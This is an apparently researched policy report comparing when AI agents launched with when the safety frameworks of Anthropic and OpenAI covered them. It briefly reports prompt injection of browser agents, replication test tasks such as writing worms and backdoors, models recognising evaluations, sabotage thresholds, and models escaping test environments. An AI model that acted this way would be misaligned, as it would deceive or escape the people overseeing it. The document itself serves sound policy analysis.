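# AI Agent Launches and Safety Framework Revisions, 2024–2026: A Timeline Comparison

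## What would it mean for a safety framework to lead or lag an agent product?

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which abilities would make one of its models dangerous, how it will test for them and what it must do if it finds them. An AI agent is a model with tools that let it search the web, run code, click through a website or send an email. It chooses its own steps towards a goal that a person has set. The first frameworks date from 2023, and most of the early agents reached customers in 2024 and 2025. Developers have continued to revise their frameworks and release agents since then.

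Dates partly settle whether a safety framework led or lagged an agent product, but the answer varies a good deal depending on which framework is compared with which product and which date is used for each. Those choices need to be made before comparing dates.

### From threat to decision

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed policies of this kind in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own. METR counted twelve published frameworks in the December 2025 edition of its survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Many of the frameworks use what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,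 2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take a certain precaution if a model turns out to have a certain ability.

The cybersecurity section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how the parts of a safety framework connect. It starts from the threat that a model could let attackers run far more attacks than they now have the people for, and derives from it a capability threshold labelled High. A model crosses this threshold if, for instance, it can automate a whole cyber operation against a reasonably well-defended target. Evaluations test whether a particular model has crossed it. If it has, OpenAI must put safeguards in place: tighter security around the model, protection against misuse before outsiders get access, and protection against the model's own misbehaviour before OpenAI's staff use it on a large scale. An internal committee, the Safety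 Advisory Group, recommends which safeguards a release needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

A higher threshold, Critical, applies even while a model is in development. If a model reaches it, OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Path to Astra* names the first model to reach that level.

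A developer can name a risk well before it has any test that would oblige it to act, and this is the case for several agent risks. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "Research Categories", which are risks the company studies but has not yet set a threshold for. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction) and autonomous replication and adaptation (a model's ability to copy itself, obtain resources and keep running without help).

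Frameworks also set a very high threshold for harm. OpenAI's covers "severe harm", by which it means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. An agent that wipes a small firm's database or buys the wrong plane ticket falls far below that threshold. So a framework with no clause on purchases is not necessarily late, because the company may have meant to deal with them elsewhere.

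### What makes a product an agent

People use the word "agent" loosely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty deployed systems, requires a product to pass all four of its tests to be called an agent.

- **Autonomy.** The product does most of the work without continuous input. The Index borrows a five-level scale based on the user's role, which runs from operator (level 1) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (level 5), and it asks for at least level 2.
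- **Goal complexity.** The user states a goal without spelling out the steps, and the product breaks it down. In practice it must reliably manage at least three tool calls on its own.
- **Environmental interaction.** The product changes something outside the conversation. Staufer and colleagues require write access to a computer and the ability to choose between tools.
- **Generality.** It copes with vague instructions and adapts to new, related tasks.

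A chatbot that runs one web search and summarises the results fails the second and third tests. A product that reads a user's calendar, finds a free evening, picks a restaurant and books the table passes both.

Staufer and colleagues apply two more filters before adding an agent to the catalogue. An agent passes the impact filter if it attracts enough public interest (10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), or if its developer is worth at least $1 billion, belongs to a recognised industry group or has signed certain safety commitments. To pass the practical filter, it must be open to the public, work off the shelf and serve general purposes. That excludes limited pre-releases and tools that only write code, although Claude Code qualifies because people can use it for other work. These filters suit a catalogue that studies a few systems closely, but they are less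 suited to a comparison of dates, since a coding tool or an early preview can do damage too. This comparison therefore keeps only the four agency tests.

How much can go wrong with an agent depends on what it can access and who is watching it. A plain chatbot usually causes harm only when a person acts on its answer, for example by running faulty code it wrote. An agent that can call tools can act without that person. But if the developer has given it only a search engine and a calendar, the range of possible accidents is fairly small.

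Computer use greatly expands what a model can do, because a model that controls the screen, mouse and keyboard can do almost anything the signed-in user can, including paying, deleting and agreeing to terms. It also reads text written by strangers, and a web page can contain instructions that the model mistakes for its user's. This attack is known as prompt injection. Staufer and colleagues found documented weaknesses of this kind in two of the five browser agents they examined.

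Coding agents edit files and run commands in a terminal. One command can install software or change a system that many people depend on, and the code the agent writes remains after the session ends. These agents also do the kind of work that AI researchers do, which raises the concern that AI could speed up its own development. Agents that run in the background start when an email arrives or a database record changes, and they may finish the job before anyone looks. Requiring the user to approve each payment provides little protection if no user is at the screen.

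This ranking is not strict, because a coding agent in a sealed container with no network connection is probably safer than a browser agent logged in to someone's bank.

### Three kinds of agentic provision

Framework clauses that bear on agents do quite different jobs, and a single verdict on "the framework" would blur them.

Some clauses set **thresholds for autonomous capability**. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, for example, if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. METR's survey lists automated AI research among the three most common threats in the frameworks, while only some frameworks cover autonomous replication. These thresholds apply to the model, not the product built around it, so if the model is below the threshold, the clause requires no extra safeguards, however many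 agents the company builds on it.

**Provisions on misalignment and loss of control** cover what a model might do against its developer's wishes, such as deceiving its overseers, sabotaging safeguards or resisting shutdown. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has a set of levels for misalignment, and xAI and the South Korean company Naver list loss of control as a risk. These risks depend on a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, and inclinations are harder to test. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and may behave differently.

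**Rules on deployment conditions** specify which files and accounts an agent may touch, whether it has network access, when it must stop and ask, and who or what monitors it. These rules are the most closely tied to the product. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that automated classifiers now monitor its Astra model whenever it uses tools, which requires roughly 20% more computing. Someone with enough access could check a rule like that on launch day without judging how capable the model is.

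One launch can therefore earn three different verdicts.

### Counting the days

The measure is a gap in days:

gap = launch date − date on which the matching provision took effect

A positive number means that the provision came first. The framework **led** if the provision took effect more than 90 days before the launch, and **tracked** the product if the provision took effect within 90 days of the launch, on either side. The framework **lagged** if the provision took effect more than 90 days after the launch or has never taken effect. The gap is measured from the date a provision first took effect, even if a later version repeats it. A provision that the developer deleted before the launch does not count as a lead, because it was not in force when customers got the product.

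Suppose an invented company, Fernhill, releases a browser agent as a research preview on 20 January 2025 and opens it to all customers on 14 July 2025. Fernhill's safety framework has one clause of each kind.

| Fernhill's clause | In force from | Gap at preview | Gap at general availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | 1 September 2024 | +141 days: led | +316 days: led |
| Loss-of-control clause | 15 March 2025 | −54 days: tracked | +121 days: led |
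| Permission and monitoring rule | 1 June 2025 | −132 days: lagged | +43 days: tracked |

If the preview counts as the launch, Fernhill's safety framework led the product on the clause least relevant to a browser agent and lagged it on the most relevant clause.

Suppose that in October 2025 Fernhill changes "we will monitor every session" to "we may monitor sessions". The gap stays at −132 days because the date the clause first appeared hasn't changed, but the company now promises much less. Each revision therefore also needs a record of whether it tightened, loosened or removed a commitment.

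*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) offers a workable test for whether a revision strengthens or weakens a commitment. Zhu traced individual commitments from one version of a framework to the next and counted a change as material if it altered any of six things: the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly the wording binds, what the developer must disclose, or what follows from a result. The scale for wording runs from "must" and "will", the most binding, through "aim to" and "may" to "recommend". Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material, but dropping one introduced by "for example" is not. If a commitment becomes stricter in one respect and laxer in another, Zhu codes it as weakened and flags it as mixed. A commitment that moves to a companion document counts as relocated instead of removed, which is a useful distinction because the commitment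 may still exist where few readers would look for it.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, 230 were classified as weakening, removing or relocating them. Language models did much of the classifying and no second person checked it independently, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. The labels describe only the text, and loosening a clause isn't always a mistake, since a company may have learned that the original wording was unworkable.

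### Where readers can disagree

The 90-day line is a convention, roughly a business quarter. Gaps of 88 and 92 days get different labels but mean the same thing, so the number of days is always more informative than the label. The 90-day band looks especially wide given the recent pace of revision. Anthropic's policy page lists version 3.0 as effective from 24 February 2026, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, which makes five versions in 134 days.

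Choosing the launch date is a bigger problem, as two of Fernhill's three verdicts show. There is a decent case for using general availability, because a preview may reach only a few thousand people and is partly meant to find out what rules the product needs. The Agent Index, for example, excludes limited pre-releases. The case for using the preview date seems stronger the more outsiders are already letting the agent act on real accounts, since a safety rule that arrives six months later does not protect them in the meantime. This report therefore uses the preview date by default and also gives the later date wherever it would change the verdict.

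A provision also has two possible dates. It could first constrain the company on its effective date, and others could first hold the company to it on its publication date. OpenAI's monitoring rule for Astra applied from 7 August 2026, but the company announced it on 18 August. California's law on frontier AI gives companies thirty days to publish a material change to a framework. Delays this short will rarely change whether a framework counts as leading or lagging. Undated edits are a bigger problem. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but one of Meta's narrowed the range of models that its framework covered. In the eight revisions that came with some account of the changes, 64% of the material changes were missing from that account or appeared without a clear direction, so anyone dating a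 clause has to compare the texts directly.

The hardest judgement is whether a general clause matches a particular product. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is clearly relevant to a coding agent but has little to do with an agent that orders groceries, even if the same model runs both. If we read clauses generously, almost any early mention of autonomy would count, and OpenAI would have led on every agent it sold, because its December 2023 framework already had a category for model autonomy. A very strict reader, who accepts only clauses that mention browsers or payments, would probably find nearly every developer late. A sensible middle course is to accept a clause if it describes something the product or its model can do, or a condition under which it runs, and also says what the developer must then do. A Research Category counts as a risk named without a threshold.

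Some rules are published outside the framework. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* as a separate document in September 2026 and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers sandboxing and monitoring, as a post in November. Neither counts as a framework provision, though either may affect an agent more than the framework does.

It is also unclear whether a clause binds the company at all. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) take the position stated in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, a clause can lead a product by a year and still leave the company free to do as it likes. What companies do under their frameworks is also evidence, and it is mixed. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on Astra after concluding in August 2026 that the model might have reached its Critical threshold.

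## Did Anthropic's scaling policy anticipate computer use, Claude Code and later agents?

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, when Claude was still essentially a chatbot, and the company had revised it eight times by July 2026. Over that period Anthropic released computer use, which lets Claude operate a desktop, then the coding agent Claude Code, and then Cowork, an agent for office files. The policy anticipated the coding agent reasonably well, because from October 2024 it had a threshold for models that can do AI research. It never had a rule about what an agent may access or change on a customer's computer. A week before launching computer use, Anthropic greatly weakened the early clause that came closest to such a rule.

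### A model that copies itself

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger barriers to misuse and protects the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) from theft by non-state actors. Under version 1.0 of the policy, a model could trigger ASL-3 by making catastrophic misuse much easier or by showing early signs of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA).

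To look for those signs, Anthropic used simpler tasks that a model would have to manage in order to replicate, each taking an expert two to eight hours. Examples included setting up a copycat of the Claude API, fine-tuning an open-source model to add a hidden backdoor, and writing a simple worm that spreads to vulnerable machines. These tasks are all done in a terminal, where coding agents now operate.

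After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported several lapses. Staff had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy and had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests also left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case. The missing techniques seem the most relevant lapse here because agent products supply this kind of help, so a model tested without it will look less autonomous than customers later find it.

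### Seven days before computer use

Version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024 and turned the ARA trigger into what Anthropic calls a checkpoint. A model that reached the old trigger automatically needed ASL-3 safeguards, whereas if a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its work on stronger safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the company had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and came to believe that abilities at that level did not call for ASL-3.

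That argument is partly fair, because a model that can set up a copycat service in a test is still far from being able to pay for its own servers and evade people trying to shut it down. But Anthropic did not keep an automatic trigger for replication at a higher threshold, though it could have.

The same revision added an AI R&D threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic worried that such models could bring advances faster than it could evaluate them. It also thought they might be an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

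Version 2.0 also changed how Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 1.0 relied on tests fixed in advance. Version 2.0 instead required the company to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold, using whatever tests it thought best, and extended the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates frameworks, called the update a step backwards because qualitative descriptions had replaced more precise thresholds and safeguards. Anthropic argues in the changelog that fixed tests can miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its best tests change too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Both sides have a point, but outsiders lost their clearest advance view of which result on agent autonomy would oblige the company to act, which the replication tasks had given them.

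Anthropic released computer use in public beta on 22 October 2024. The company was presumably preparing the launch and the policy revision at the same time, but the changelog does not connect them. The original trigger would have preceded computer use by 399 days if it had remained in force for another week. The checkpoint that replaced it preceded the launch by seven days, which counts as tracking, and concerned long software tasks more than control of a screen.

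### Claude Code and the automated researcher

The match is much closer for Claude Code. Anthropic released it as a research preview on 24 February 2025, 132 days after the AI R&D threshold took effect, and made it generally available on 22 May.

Two revisions fell between the preview and the general release. Version 2.1, of 31 March, split the threshold into two levels, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out as follows:

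- AI R&D-4 is the ability to do everything that a junior Anthropic researcher in a fully remote job would do. It requires ASL-3 security, plus a written case that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels.
- AI R&D-5 is the ability to dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and in how efficiently algorithms use it. It requires at least ASL-4 security, which should keep out thieves who work for a state.

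In version 2.1, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Claude Code's general release. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders of any kind. Anthropic explained that the danger for AI R&D-4 generally comes from AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company rather than from theft of the model weights.

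The threshold that best fits Claude Code was mainly about Claude doing Anthropic's own research, and only incidentally about what customers did with the product. Anthropic did not think any model had crossed it, so the launch required no extra safeguards. Version 2.2 of the policy gave an AI system subverting its operators' goals as an example of a future risk, but required a written case about misaligned goals only once a model reached AI R&D-4. The policy set no threshold for cyberattacks, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing them.

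By the winter of 2025–26 Anthropic was finding AI R&D-4 hard to rule out. On 10 February 2026 it said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confident answers were getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already raised the problem with Opus 4.5. This mattered because version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

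Anthropic responded by doing much of the required work anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 alongside the February statement. These reports include much of what AI R&D-4 would have required in a written case. Two weeks after that statement, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped AI R&D-4.

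### Cowork and the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had released Cowork shortly before, as a research preview on 12 January 2026. It can read, edit and create files in a folder on the user's computer, and it gives people who do not program something similar to Claude Code.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect 43 days later, on 24 February. Its core is a table with columns for capability thresholds, Anthropic's own plans and recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do, but it does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

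One row of the table, on misaligned AI, was called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" in version 3.0 and "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" by version 3.4, with the same definition. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity to pursue goals on their own and to deceive. These systems meet the threshold if they could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

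The industry recommendation for this row is that a developer make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. The argument would probably draw on restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic itself plans to publish Risk Reports every three to six months describing its models' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

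The threshold only loosely describes Cowork, since a user's folder of expense receipts is not a sensitive asset in the relevant sense. Anthropic thinks the threshold will apply first to systems used heavily inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about its own safety.

The new clause is broader than AI R&D-4 but weaker. Anthropic must now write about sabotage even if its models cannot yet replace a junior researcher. But version 2.2 required the company to show that it had reduced the risk to acceptable levels, while version 3.0 requires it to report the risk and explain why the benefits justify it. Under Zhu's rule for changes that both strengthen and weaken a policy, this would count as a weakening, flagged as mixed.

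The main objection to version 3.0 was to its split between plans and recommendations. Version 2.2 had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 turned much of that into advice to the industry. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told *Time* magazine that he understood the change but worried that, without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

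Anthropic argues in its defence that one company cannot solve a collective problem. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument is coherent, but outsiders would find it hard to test, because a company can nearly always point to a rival about to overtake it.

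### What counts as twice as fast

Anthropic has had the most trouble with the row on automated R&D. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous because it could mean researchers becoming twice as productive or AI itself improving twice as fast. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, specified the second meaning.

Doubling the rate of progress is very different from doubling researchers' productivity, as an example in version 3.4 shows. Suppose a developer normally triples its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for an effective scale-up of 3 × 3 = 9. To double the rate of progress, it must fit two such years into one, for a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily achieve that.

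The next two versions did not change this threshold. Version 3.2 (29 April) allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 (26 May) revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons and adjusted when Anthropic must analyse a single model between Risk Reports.

Version 3.4, of 8 July, revised the threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic now considers it met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, relative to both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Automated research must also plausibly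 contribute a lot to the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Under the revision, AI can cross the threshold only if the overall pace of progress rises. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old speed, but AI tools bring it back up. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened otherwise, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall pace has not risen and might stay level. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. That aim is defensible, but it means that agents could be doing a very large share of the company's research before the clause applies.

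Version 3.4 also guarantees fewer employees access to unredacted Risk Reports. Anthropic had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, and it now promises to show them to at least 200 employees.

### A threshold met before any model met it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 divides its argument about misalignment into eight claims. Two of these are that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist unnoticed. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

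In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, the outside reviewer METR agreed with the report's conclusion on automated research that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR separately estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the gain to help from AI.

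METR published its review on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic had concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns a single model and the declaration concerns the direction of the company's research.

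It is unclear which duties now apply. Several obligations in version 3.4 apply to a "highly capable" model, defined as one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated R&D threshold. For example, if a Risk Report covers such a model and Anthropic significantly redacts the public version, an outside review becomes compulsory. The policy does not explain what happens when the company declares the threshold met based on models it has not yet built.

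Anthropic's own plan for this threshold has five parts, and the company had made progress on at least two of them before the declaration. By April 2026 it had launched its "moonshot" security research projects. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October, almost three months early, the company completed a system for finding jailbreaks, which was intended to match or beat all the participants in its bug bounty programme. The other parts are systematic alignment assessments, externally reviewed Risk Reports, and a complete log of critical AI development work, which AI would scan for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The log is the closest the policy comes to a rule on how agents must run, but it covers only Anthropic's own development work.

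### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced several delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry had to slow down. Press coverage tended to treat three separate measures as one.

- Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. Amodei gave no end date.
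- It delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, limiting its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- It put off the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment.

The six weeks apply to pretraining, according to the passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, applied them to the public release, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also led with the release.

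As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

### Did the policy require the pause?

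Anthropic's scaling policy almost certainly did not anticipate computer use, Claude Code or later agents. Version 3.4 obliges Anthropic to delay development and deployment in only two situations, both set out in an appendix on competitors. In the first, Anthropic has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at or near that level can make a strong safety case, and it must delay until it matches them. The first condition is hard to meet if, as Amodei writes, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His essay also argues for new laws, which would be odd if the second condition were already met.

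The plan for the automated R&D threshold does not include a pause either. The text supports the release pause slightly more, because Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first generation. But Amodei was applying a higher standard, suited to more capable models, and the policy does not define one.

The policy does leave Anthropic free to pause. Since version 3.1 it has stated explicitly that the company may hold back a model in circumstances that the appendix does not cover, and version 3.4 adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Amodei presented the training delay in that spirit, as a proactive step that no incident had prompted, although Johnson notes that models from Anthropic and other companies had escaped test environments that summer. (Anthropic deals with its legal duties in a separate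 compliance framework.)

Anthropic may adopt a written rule on pace. In its 19 October roadmap, it planned a framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). However, Anthropic treats its roadmap goals as public targets rather than hard commitments.

This bears on the dispute over version 3.0. Anthropic paused alone even though it had declined to promise that it would. It can also resume whenever it is satisfied with its own progress, and no clause would let an outsider object.

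Critics mostly complained that the delays were too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thought this a slight underestimate. The figure is low because Anthropic would continue its research during the delay. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, since it would apply to each new model. Lifland estimated that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

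Häggström (2026) was harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei claims more broadly that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards better practices in a "race to the top". Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company also pulls them towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad trade if its best practices are still inadequate.

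The training delay may also have changed nothing. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another cited the staff transfers as evidence that the delay involved a real sacrifice. Evaluators from METR and other organisations now have what Anthropic calls employee-like access to its models, so they may be able to settle the question.

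Amodei argues that the six weeks are substantial in a race with such narrow leads, and that a longer unilateral stop would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. For longer waits, the essay suggests legislation with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer. This is consistent with the reasoning behind version 3.0, and it is a reason to expect little more from the policy itself, whatever agents Anthropic releases next. Of the three measures, the limit on internal deployment may matter most for agents, because it restricts what a finished model can do now.

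### The dates side by side

Claude Code appears twice, once for its preview and once for its general release, but the verdict is the same for both. The last row covers rules on deployment conditions.

| Product | Date | Nearest provision | Gap in days | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, public beta | 22 October 2024 | Autonomy checkpoint, version 2.0 (15 October 2024) | +7: tracked | Weakened: replaced an automatic trigger for ASL-3 |
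| Claude Code, research preview | 24 February 2025 | AI R&D threshold, version 2.0 (15 October 2024) | +132: led | Strengthened: new threshold |
| Claude Code, general availability | 22 May 2025 | AI R&D threshold, version 2.0 (15 October 2024) | +219: led | Clarified: version 2.1 split it into two levels |
| Cowork, research preview | 12 January 2026 | High-stakes sabotage threshold, version 3.0 (24 February 2026) | −43: tracked | Mixed: broader than AI R&D-4, with a weaker duty |
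| All three products | 2024–2026 | Limits on what a customer's agent may access or do | None up to version 3.4: lagged | No change |

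## What did OpenAI's Preparedness Framework say about autonomy as Operator, Codex and ChatGPT agent launched?

Anthropic removed the automatic trigger from its nearest autonomy clause a week before it released computer use. OpenAI's equivalent clause was still in force when Operator, the company's browser agent, reached its first customers in January 2025. OpenAI demoted the clause twelve weeks later, before it released Codex and ChatGPT agent. The framework still applied to agents after that, but ChatGPT agent had to meet its High safeguards because it might help someone make a biological weapon, rather than because of its autonomy.

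### Four levels of autonomy

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* took effect on 18 December 2023 and tracked four categories of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and "model autonomy". OpenAI included autonomy because it would let people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need it to steal its own weights, improve itself or acquire resources.

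| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions on explicit instruction | Nothing specific |
| Medium | Reliably chain varied actions and acquire resources, such as a rented server or a paid freelance job; or complete well-specified coding tasks in a small test repository | Nothing specific |
| High | Carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks in a production codebase that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Harden security, and withhold the model until mitigations bring it down to Medium |
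| Critical | Survive and replicate profitably in the wild with minimal instruction, steal its own weights past current security, or do AI research with no human help | Stop making the model more capable until mitigations bring it down to High, and have dependable evidence that it won't start Critical-level tasks unasked |

The framework's Medium level for autonomy describes quite a capable agent. OpenAI could release a model that rented servers and took on freelance work without adding any safeguards for its autonomy. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed but thought the High threshold for autonomy was too high. The early agents support his view, because a model had to do original machine-learning work inside a production codebase before the category could delay a release. The clause therefore covered browser agents without constraining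 them. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI originally planned to rate each model before and after mitigation, and illustrated this with an invented scorecard. In the example, a model that can chain actions and acquire resources scores Medium, then drops to Low after mitigation limits it to single actions taken when told to. That mitigation might work for a chatbot, but it removes the ability that an agent's customers are paying for. OpenAI later abandoned the scoring method for broader reasons. In version 2, OpenAI called it "flawed" to rerun capability tests on a safeguarded model, and promised to assess how well each safeguard works instead.

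### Operator, o3-mini and deep research

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for Pro subscribers in the United States, as Silicon Republic reported. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), published the same day, rated the model Low for autonomy.

OpenAI based the rating on tests of autonomous replication. It adapted them to a macOS desktop that Operator controlled through the screen, and ran each task ten times with a limit of 400 steps. Operator registered with a cloud provider and started a machine with a powerful AI chip in 60% of attempts, or 80% with more detailed prompts. It never completed the other two main tasks, setting up a proxy for OpenAI's API and loading a small open model in a software container.

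Much of Operator's trouble came from reading long keys and wallet addresses off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, which led it to get characters wrong. It created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, compared with 86% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on.

The Low rating is debatable. The beta reserved Low for single-step tasks, but a product that fills a shopping basket and takes it to the checkout is designed to chain actions. The beta also listed starting a cloud server as an example of Medium. OpenAI can fairly reply that Medium requires a model to do such things robustly and across a diverse set of tasks, and that its grading rule required a score above 10% on every main task. The rating made little practical difference, because OpenAI could also have released a Medium model.

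Eight days later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model, and its system card. OpenAI (2025) rated o3-mini Medium for autonomy, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. With tools, it fixed 61% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. To rule out High, OpenAI relied on tests closer to AI research. O3-mini scored 0% on one that involved reproducing code changes OpenAI staff had made.

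That zero is weak evidence, because OpenAI suspected that o3-mini got the format for calling its tools wrong. The model repeatedly tried to use a tool that didn't exist. OpenAI also warned that all its results were lower bounds, which better prompting or scaffolding could raise substantially. As with Anthropic's early tests, the score may understate what an agent product built on the model could do.

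The third rating came after the product had launched. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced a tool that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report, available to Pro subscribers from 2 February. In a note added the next day, preserved in a forum post titled *OpenAI introduces deep research in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI rated the model Medium risk and promised a system card once subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan got access. They got access on 25 February, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is dated the same day, 23 days after the launch.

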